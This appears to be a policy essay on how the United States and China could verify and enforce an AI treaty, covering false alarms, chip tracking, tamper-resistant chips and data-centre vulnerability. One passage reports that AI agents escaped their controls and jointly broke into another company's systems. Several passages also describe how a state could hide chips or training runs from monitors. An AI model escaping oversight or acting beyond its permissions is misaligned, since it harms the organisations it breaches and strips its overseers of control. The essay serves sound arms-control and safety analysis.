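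Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, studied a related problem in trade. Most trade agreements have an escape clause, which lets a government break its commitments for a while without ending the agreement. In their model, two governments face unpredictable pressure from domestic firms to raise trade barriers. A government under pressure can keep its commitments, pay a penalty to escape them for one period, or cheat, which ends the agreement.

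Suppose a government values the agreement's future at 5. It would gain 1 from breaking the rules in an ordinary year and 8 in a crisis.

| Penalty for escaping | Ordinary year | Crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Escapes | Escapes |
| 3 | Complies | Escapes, then returns |
| 6 | Complies | Cheats, and the agreement ends |

An agreement survives a moderate penalty because the government willingly accepts the penalty to preserve future cooperation. The other side tolerates the government's escape from the terms because it may need a similar escape later. Rosendorff and Milner argue that this also makes agreements easier to reach, since neither side has to follow the original terms in every crisis.

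Their evidence from trade fits the idea that governments use an escape clause less when it is more burdensome. Governments used the main escape clause of the world trade rules only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, when it could require them to compensate exporters or face retaliation. They used the less burdensome anti-dumping rules over 2,000 times from 1970. Later negotiators reduced the burden of the escape clause by ruling out retaliation for the first three years of each use.

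Rosendorff and Milner note that the INF Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and most SALT agreements had no escape clause. They suggest this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over arms control than over trade. Another reason may be that a government can remove a tariff after a crisis, but a new missile and the knowledge gained from building it will remain. An escape clause therefore suits limits on activities that a state can stop and undo.

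The same reasoning applies to a leader who wants to waive a punishment. He will do so whenever punishing is inconvenient if the waiver is too easy to use, but if it is too hard, he may ignore the law altogether, as Trump did with the TikTok law.

In the treaty example, no fixed penalty for waiving the punishment works. The leader must lose more than 6 from a waiver to stop a guilty state from buying its way out, but less than 3 if he is to spare a state he knows is innocent. The penalty therefore has to depend on the evidence. A leader could waive the punishment freely once the judging body withdrew its finding, but would otherwise need a vote of the legislature. The threat remains almost as credible as long as he doesn't control the judging body.

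### From first alarm to full response

The following sequence, for an imaginary treaty between two states, combines the five safeguards.

| Day | What happens | Where a false alarm ends | How a guilty state could stall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A monitor raises an alarm, and the accuser asks privately for an explanation | The accused explains, and the accuser drops the charge | It gives partial answers, but the clock keeps running |
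| 20 | A second source checks, with an inspection if necessary | The second source finds no breach | It cleans the site or refuses entry, but a refusal counts as confirmation |
| 30 | If the second source confirms the alarm, mild measures begin and a panel hears the case | The panel rejects the charge, and the measures lapse | It disputes the evidence or tries to influence the panel |
| 60 | If the panel finds a breach, the full response will begin in 15 days | New evidence leads the panel to withdraw its finding | It offers the leader a concession for a waiver |
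| 75 | The full response begins | A later review clears the accused, and the response ends without a vote | It retaliates or looks for help from its allies |

The full response goes ahead by default only after the panel makes a finding, so the accused escapes it if nobody acts before then. The governments should choose the panel and its reserve members when they sign the treaty, because a state that can reject candidates later could keep the panel empty, as Russia and China did at the UN.

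Suppose the two sources are as accurate as before, and the panel confirms 90% of the real breaches that reach it but also upholds 10% of the false alarms. A violator then faces the full response 73% of the time, and a complying state faces it about once in 4,000 years.

A 73% chance of losing 6 is just enough to deter a violator that gains 4. But if the wait raises its gain to 5, the punishment has to make it lose almost 7.

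This schedule would be too slow if a state could secure a lasting advantage within 75 days. The governments could save time by running the explanation, the inspection and the panel's hearing at the same time. They could also begin the mild measures at the first alarm, but if breaches are as rare as in the earlier example, most of those measures would fall on innocent states.

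## Who could commit Washington and Beijing to punish a breach of AI limits?

The schedule above assumes a treaty with limits that a state could breach, but in early December 2026 the United States and China had no such treaty on AI. They had a dialogue, plans for a channel to report incidents, and an unwritten understanding about military decisions.

### Talks without limits

Presidents Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington on 25 September. It produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the White House said the two countries would set up a channel for incidents and exchange views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). China's State Council described the same plans but kept the term AI (ChinaTechNews.com,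 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can work, each government would have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. A state that hid an incident might be breaking a promise, but the channel would not limit what either country builds.

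Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and the channel was being set up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither government seems to have announced that the round of talks due that month took place.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither side has explained how it would work. An accuser could hardly show a breach, since nobody has defined what counts as involvement.

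### Is Congress the hawk?

The best evidence about who in Washington would punish China comes from the dispute over AI chips. American companies design the most advanced ones, so cutting off sales is an obvious response to a Chinese breach.

In 2025 the president got his way over chip exports to China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wanted the annual defence bill to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips before companies could export them to China. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the chipmaker Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, to remove the measure. The administration then licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips.

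The tabloid Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing records released by the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Far fewer chips may have arrived. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, and Nvidia has since stopped selling them in China.

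Congress tried again in 2026 with three bills:

| Bill | Main effect |
| --- | --- |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress more control over export approvals |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by companies in allied countries |

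Beijing denounced the bills in July, when senators moved to put them in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). They gained support in November after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. The administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers without endorsing them (The Korea Times, 2026, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*). The White House had even added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres.

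On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the bills in the final defence package. Both houses still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it.

The AI Overwatch Act might bind the president less than its supporters hope. *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* (Hindustan Times, citing the Financial Times) reports that the proposals could let Congress block sales the administration has already approved. Under the *Chadha* ruling, Congress would have to pass a new law for each block, and the president could veto it. The 18-month ban looks stronger, because it would already be law and officials would comply by refusing licences.

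Congress is clearly tougher on chip sales than Trump. But these bills would restrict China whether or not it kept an AI agreement. If China expects to lose the chips anyway, the threat of losing them gives it no reason to comply.

A ban also uses up a punishment in advance. If half of the violator's loss of 6 in the treaty example came from losing American chips, a ban would leave a loss of only 3 to threaten, which is too little to deter a breach. By 1998, the Pressler amendment had weakened the threat against Pakistan in the same way.

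Congress could instead write a law that allowed some chip sales to China while it complied with an AI treaty and stopped them if China was found in breach. The hawks' threat would then depend on China's conduct. But they would have to vote for selling chips to China, and the sponsors of the current bills have shown no sign of wanting that.

### The agency that issues the licences

The Commerce Department would have to carry out a chip embargo, since its Bureau of Industry and Security issues export licences. But the department has recently been less hawkish than Congress. Lawmakers have criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the administration's refusal to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out.

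On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that companies would need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although firms based in the United States are exempt. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed Commerce to issue the rule.

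Trump reportedly put off tougher limits before he went to Shenzhen. "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters.

An agency whose head the president can dismiss is a poor choice for strategic delegation, because the president can override it with almost no difficulty. Beijing seems to understand that the president makes the decision. Chim Lee, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told CNA that China sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. Another economist calls him "Xi's best option" in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In the treaty example, a violator likewise takes its offer to whoever would accept the smallest concession.

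A hawkish Congress makes that harder, but it may also discourage Beijing from negotiating. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, said Trump was less able to keep his promises after the Democrats won both houses in November. She thought AI safety talks had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal, partly because Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to".

### Can anyone bind Xi?

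China has no obvious counterpart to Congress. Its legislature, the National People's Congress, can pass laws that bind the government, but the Communist Party controls it and Xi leads the party. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on his presidency, one of the few formal rules that constrained him.

China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 resembles a mandatory response law. It provides that the state "shall employ non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, but it leaves the decision on those measures to the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The law states what China intends to do without giving the decision to anyone who might disagree with Xi.

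Beijing's record of retaliation is probably more convincing than its laws. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many manufacturers need. In November 2026 it threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. Xi may also expect to stay in power long enough to benefit from a reputation for retaliating, unlike an American president in his second term.

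But the two governments soon agreed to shelve the 2025 measures as part of a trade truce. The truce was useful to both economies, and a renegotiation-proof punishment has to survive bargains like it. Public anger would not prevent such a bargain, since Beijing has some control over how much backlash it faces at home for backing down.

Suppose Congress binds the American president to punish breaches, but nobody binds Xi. In the treaty example, China complies because it expects punishment for cheating. The United States can still gain 4 by cheating, because Xi would lose 3 by punishing it and only 1 by forgiving. If he foresees this, he has reason to refuse the treaty or to demand a concession before signing. American hawks can't reassure him, because they want to punish Chinese breaches and may not mind American ones.

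The imbalance would matter less if China could punish a breach without hurting itself much. It would disappear if Xi expected to lose more by forgiving a breach than by punishing it, as he might if the breach threatened to give the United States a lasting lead in AI.

### Three plans for enforcement

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop a race to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Three of these proposals differ in who decides whether to punish a breach.

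The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those that use more than 10²². An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Enforcement tools include export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition of member countries would disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary.

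The two governments could use these tools together against a third country, but it is harder to see how the council would punish one of its founders. If the council needs the consent of both, the accused can block a response, as a permanent member can in the UN Security Council. Each government could verify the other's compliance itself, so the injured one would probably also have to decide alone how to respond. Scher and colleagues want few states to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly, but this would also make it easier for Washington and Beijing to bargain away a punishment.

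Plan A is a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. In Gan's summary (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

One objection to Plan A is that it lacks decision procedures. Inspectors may report an undeclared data centre, but someone must then decide whether it is a breach and whether to end the pause. The omission matters more because the plan lasts so long. A president who took office in January 2029 would have to leave by January 2037, so a successor would be responsible for at least the last three years of the pause.

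Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance in AI. It might start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, attack the data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction.

Each government would decide for itself when to attack. Its threat to attack is believable if it would rather risk a conflict than be dominated. David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft, argued later in 2025 that the proposed trigger for sabotage was too vague and might come too late. A leader would also have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power over a danger he could not yet prove, and might well prefer to wait.

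| Proposal | Who decides to punish | Main response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A council led by the United States and China, or the injured state if the council is divided | Sanctions, export controls and disruption of the project |
| Plan A | Unclear | Presumably, ending the pause |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each state alone | Cyberattacks, then physical attacks |

None of the three seems to rely on domestic hand-tying. The MIRI draft calls for legal prohibitions, but these would stop researchers from doing dangerous work and would not force a president to respond to a foreign breach. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate. Doing so publicly could create an audience cost, but their argument depends mainly on each state's fear of losing.

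### When is restarting worth the risk?

Gan examines whether a country would carry out its threat to end a pause. In his model, two countries have stopped advancing their AI and one secretly starts again. If monitors catch it in time, the other country can restart its own programme or keep waiting.

The choice depends on how much a country values survival (Y) and how much it values control over the future (Z). Gan assumes that a catastrophe, which would destroy both, has a 20% chance of happening if one country advances and a 40% chance if both do. A country that waits leaves all control to its rival. If it restarts, it gets half the control on average. Development costs 0.8 and waiting costs 0.2, so the two options are worth

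restart: 0.6 × (Y + Z/2) − 0.8

wait: 0.8 × Y − 0.2.

Restarting is therefore better only if the control it recovers is worth more than the extra cost and the extra danger:

0.3 × Z > 0.6 + 0.2 × Y.

In Gan's baseline, Y is 1 and Z is 4. The left side is then 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the country restarts in its own interest and does not need a hawk to make it.

Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z, so other values are worth trying. The table shows the results his formulas give for cases he does not work out.

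| Who decides | Y | Z | Restart | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gan's baseline government | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A government that values survival more | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| A delegate who values control more | 4 | 5 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The second government would wait, because a bigger risk of catastrophe matters more to it than regaining half the control. With Z at 4, it waits whenever Y is above 3. So a government that is very afraid of AI has a strong reason to want a pause but may find it hard to threaten to end one.

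If its rival has the same values as the second government, the rival gets 5.2 from keeping the pause and 5.6 from cheating that draws no response, so it will cheat if it expects the other country to wait.

Strategic delegation would solve this part of the problem, because a delegate with Z at 5 would restart. The rival would then get only 2.8 if caught in time, so it would comply if it thought the chance of being caught was above one in seven.

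But the delegate restores a threat to resume a dangerous race. If deterrence fails and she carries out the threat, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's example rises from 20% to 40%. The government that appointed her is then worse off by its own standards, with a payoff of 2.8 instead of 3.0, and every other country faces the extra risk too.

### The offer to pause again

Gan also assumes that a country that has begun to advance cannot stop before the game ends. This rules out the renegotiation that undermined punishments in the opening example, but a real violator could offer to stop once its rival caught it.

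In Gan's baseline, a pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race 1.0. If inspectors could undo the violator's head start, both countries would prefer to resume the pause. The threat to restart is therefore not renegotiation-proof, even though restarting is better than waiting.

A delegate who values control more would also accept the offer. With Y at 4 and Z at 5, she values the pause at 5.65 and the race at 3.1. Raising Z further widens the gap, because a catastrophe would destroy the control she wants. An official would refuse the offer only if she gained something from the restart itself, as the hawk does in the treaty example. In the baseline, that gain would have to be more than 1.5.

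Accepting the offer could still preserve some deterrence if the violator had to give up more than its head start, for instance by admitting more inspectors or surrendering chips. A delegate who would restart if the talks failed could demand more than a government that would wait.

The lawmakers most worried about Chinese dominance, including some sponsors of the chip bills, would probably be Washington's most believable delegates for this threat. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. Lawmakers who agree with her would be much less believable. They might be among the strongest supporters of a treaty, but China would have good reason to doubt that they would restart the race to punish a breach. They could more credibly threaten sanctions, or a chip embargo if Congress still allowed some chip exports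 to China.

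## Would a binding response make a false accusation over AI more dangerous?

In Gan's model, every finding of a breach is true, so a country restarts its AI programme only when its rival has really cheated. Real monitors would make mistakes, because most signs of an AI breach also have innocent explanations.

### What would a breach look like?

A state that secretly trained a banned AI system would need specialised chips, electricity and staff. Monitors could count chips, search satellite images for undeclared data centres, study electricity records, inspect declared sites and listen to informants.

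Nobody has traced all of the world's leading AI chips to their owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million out of 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Some of those could be in a secret data centre, and others could belong to small firms that publish little about their equipment.

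Monitors can recognise a large data centre more easily than a small one. The table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, measures size in H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips.

| Size | What monitors could notice | What else looks similar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers beside a small building, and a steady 10-megawatt load | For the load: cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
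| 1,000 H100s | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Many shops and offices |

MIRI's draft treaty would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which are far too small to recognise from space. A search that found nothing wouldn't prove innocence either, because a state that tried hard might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

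Few error rates have been published, and most of them concern missed breaches rather than false alarms. A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer for finding data centres in satellite images identified every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often the program mistook another building for a data centre. False alarm rates for the other methods are also hard to find, and nobody has yet run a monitoring system for an AI treaty.

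Even a low false-positive rate could produce many suspects. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. If monitors examined 20,000 of them and wrongly suspected one in 1,000, they would have 20 innocent sites to investigate.

Inspectors inside a declared data centre can count the chips, but they must also work out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power readings alone would be enough against a state trying to deceive them. Inspectors could repeat part of the declared work, but they would need a computer that both countries trusted with their secrets. A state could also divide a banned training run among several sites, so heavy traffic between ordinary data centres might look suspicious.

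Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough for answering users' questions but not for joining a large training run. Inspectors would check a physical limit instead of interpreting a power reading, which should mean fewer false alarms.

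Whistleblowers and staff interviews could reveal many kinds of breach. But an informant can misunderstand or lie about a project, and the accused state may be unable to disprove the claim without opening secret facilities.

### Agents that nobody sent

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No government had ordered the attack. OpenAI has since overhauled its response system, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

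Suppose American agents got into a Chinese laboratory in the same way while an AI treaty was in force. Beijing might think that Washington had ordered a cyberattack, that an American company was running a more capable system than the treaty allowed, or that a company had lost control of a lawful one. Investigators might find similar traces in all three cases. Beijing would learn little from an American denial, because a guilty government would issue one too.

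The risk would be greater if the two states relied on sabotage to deter each other. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that mutual assured AI malfunction, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend mainly on the threat of retaliation, so a government would have to expect sabotage even if it had attacked nobody. That government could easily mistake stray AI agents for the first covert attack.

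The treaty would also have to specify whether an event like this is a breach. If governments are responsible for every AI system on their territory, it is a breach, and a mandatory response law would require punishing an accident. But if governments are responsible only for what they order, a guilty government can blame a company. One compromise would be to excuse accidents that a government reports promptly, for instance through the planned incident channel.

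### Is there time to check?

In Gan's main example, two countries pause while one is six months ahead. If the follower secretly restarts immediately, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that restarts later advances faster. If it waits one year, it needs 8.6 months to catch up, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.74, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

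The leader has to discover the breach and respond within that time. The shorter the response window, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. With Gan's baseline values, this monitoring becomes too expensive for the two countries once the window falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

Gan also calculates how a delay between discovering a breach and restarting would shorten the window. Time spent checking whether an alarm is real would shorten it in the same way, though he doesn't discuss this.

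| Delay before responding | How long both countries can sustain the agreement | The same, if monitoring costs half as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 months | 31.8 months |
| One month | 14.8 months | 30.6 months |
| Two months | 10.9 months | 25.4 months |

Two months is about what the schedule proposed earlier allows for an explanation, an inspection and a hearing.

Checking shortens the agreement in these figures, but false alarms shorten it too. Suppose a government that acts at once has a 10% chance of restarting the race by mistake. Cooperation is then worth less, so both countries are more tempted to cheat and less willing to spend on monitoring. Gan's formulas then imply that the agreement lasts only about eight months. If two months of checking removed every false alarm, the agreement would last 10.9 months, so checking would be worthwhile. If checking removed only half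 of them, the agreement would last about six months, and the countries would do better to act at once.

The governments could gain time in other ways. As the table shows, halving the cost of monitoring more than makes up for a two-month delay. Gan also finds that, with no delay, the agreement can last 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable to both.

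If China, as the follower, had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short to sustain an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost, even without any checking. So although a chip ban leaves Washington with less to threaten, it might also give Washington more time to investigate an alarm.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is much more pessimistic. It warns that once chips and banned software techniques have accumulated for years, a single project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week. This is not directly comparable to Gan's estimate, which is of when a follower would catch up with a paused leader. But if Forethought is right, no government could finish checking an alarm in time, and each would be tempted to cheat first for fear that the other was about to.

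### What would a false alarm lead to?

The government in the last section that valued survival highly got 5.2 from cooperation and 2.8 from a race. Suppose that false alarms end the agreement with probability f and lead to an outcome worth X. The agreement is then worth

5.2 × (1 − f) + X × f.

It is better than having no agreement if the result is above 2.8. The calculation is only illustrative, because Gan's model has no false alarms and the two lowest values of X in the table are invented.

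| What a false alarm leads to | X | Value of the agreement if f is 10% | Worse than no agreement if f is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The race resumes | 2.8 | 4.96 | Never |
| The catastrophe in Gan's model | −0.8 | 4.60 | 40% |
| A serious conflict | −10 | 3.68 | 16% |
| A major war | −50 | −0.32 | 4% |

If a false alarm only restarts the race, the agreement is still worth having, because the countries would otherwise have been racing all along. In Gan's catastrophe, the government loses everything it values and still has to pay for developing AI. The last two rows assume that the government considers a war much worse than this. A government that considers the two equally bad can tolerate a 40% chance of a false alarm.

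In the earlier arithmetic, a monitor raised a false alarm in 5% of the years without a breach. If two complying countries monitored each other with that error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a two-year pause would be about 19%. That is too high if a false alarm leads to a serious conflict. Requiring a second, independent source to confirm each alarm would lower the chance to about 1%.

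When the possible outcome is a major war, a binding response can turn a useful agreement into a harmful one. Suppose the chance of a false alarm is 6%, and leaders who were free to choose would recognise half of these alarms as mistakes. The chance of a war by mistake would then be 3%, and the agreement would be better than none. If a law forced the leaders to respond every time, the chance would be 6%, and they would be better off without the agreement.

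False alarms also weaken deterrence. Without them, this government's rival complies if its chance of being caught is above 14%. If a complying state has a 10% chance of ending up in a race anyway, the threshold rises to 23%.

A harsher response can deter cheating even when the chance of detection is lower. If the response leaves the violator with a payoff of −10, a 3% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating when there are no false alarms, and 12% is enough when there are. Governments with poor monitoring may therefore prefer harsh responses, even though poor monitoring probably produces more false alarms.

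### Which responses can a government take back?

| Response | What the accuser can undo | What it can't undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resumed development | It can stop again if the rival also stops | Both countries keep what they learned |
| Chip sanctions | It can allow exports again | Lost sales, and the time the buyer went without chips |
| Remote shutdown | It can let the chips run again | Harm to people who relied on them |
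| Destruction of data centres | Very little | Lost chips and buildings, and perhaps lives |

Chip sanctions are the easiest to reverse, but they work slowly because a violator keeps the chips it already has. Gan estimates that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen its initial catch-up time by only 1.3 months, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader's work would add 2.9 months.

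The leader might sensibly respond to an alarm by first tightening security around its own research. This would gain it some time to investigate and do little harm to an innocent rival. Plan A would largely remove that option because, as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains, it would make public how companies train their most advanced systems.

Remote shutdown may be slower and harder to reverse than it sounds. Axios notes that no single switch can turn AI off, since powerful systems run across many computers. In a monitored data centre, however, the operator can cut power to every chip from one point. This would punish the accused state, but it wouldn't stop a breach at a hidden site. It could also do a lot of damage if hospitals or banks depended on the AI systems that were shut down.

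### Chips that enforce the rules

Chips could also prevent some breaches. In *Part III* of a series for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss adding a secure processor to each AI chip. It could check the chip's activity, block forbidden uses and disable the chip if someone tampered with it. If it blocked a breach, there would be no finding to delay and no punishment for a leader to cancel. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

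A mistake by such a processor would often do less harm than a mistaken sanction. If it blocked a lawful computation, engineers could correct the rule and run the computation again. But a design flaw could stop many chips at once, and a chip that wrongly detected tampering might disable itself permanently.

Rivals would also worry about hidden weaknesses in the design. Aarne and Petrie consider giving each chip two security processors, one made by each side, and locking the chip if the processors disagree. Neither side could then secretly control the chip through its own processor, but a fault in either processor might lock the chip even if no one had broken a rule.

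They also suggest testing one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of testing at least one would be 63%. Monitors would still have to search for older or secretly made chips that lack the processor, so a state could be falsely accused of hiding them.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A goes much further and prepares both countries to destroy their newest data centres. It warns that the chips built during a long slowdown would make any later race faster and more dangerous. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, an essay by a Plan A co-author, explains that the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal broke down, neither could defend its sites, so each would destroy them before its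 rival could seize them. 80,000 Hours mentions another option, giving each country a kill switch for the other's data centres.

Both countries would keep smaller reserves of chips elsewhere, in proportion to their strength before the deal. They would then return to roughly the old balance instead of racing with everything they had built since. The essay argues that sites far from the rival would be more dangerous, because the two countries might fight over them, one might capture and hold them, or neither might destroy them. Nobody would have to fire a missile if the owners blew up their own data centres.

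Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable sites could encourage a government to strike first, or to destroy those sites hastily during a false alarm. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, let a government wait to see whether a warning is real. A government that expects to lose its data centres has much less reason to wait.

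A comment under *AI 2040*, a critical review of Plan A, adds that nuclear powers can detect incoming missiles by radar, but the warning of a dangerous AI project would probably come from experts who often disagree. A country that depended less on AI chips might also start the destruction on purpose, because its rival would lose more. Earlier in the same discussion, one of Plan A's authors had replied to the review that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even without detailed rules for settling disputes.

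The temptation to strike first depends largely on the reserves. If both countries have declared them honestly, the attacker gains little, because it loses its own new data centres too. A country has more reason to strike first if it has hidden extra chips or thinks its rival has. The Plan A essay cites an estimate that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. That would be roughly 100,000 chips today, and monitors might struggle to prove whether they existed.

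If the destruction went as planned, both countries would lose valuable data centres after a false alarm but would be left in something like the original race. If the destruction instead had a one-in-ten chance of causing a major war, the average outcome of a false alarm in the example would be −2.5. The agreement would then be worse than no agreement if the chance of a false alarm was above 31%. The essay also cites an estimate that the deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. Most such failures might be unrelated to false alarms, but any collapse would require the destruction to go as planned under pressure.

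Friedman would start with narrower obligations, concessions that governments can reverse, and outside help with disputes. Plan A could add similar procedures, but a government that expected its rival to seize a data centre within hours could not wait for a panel to hear the case.
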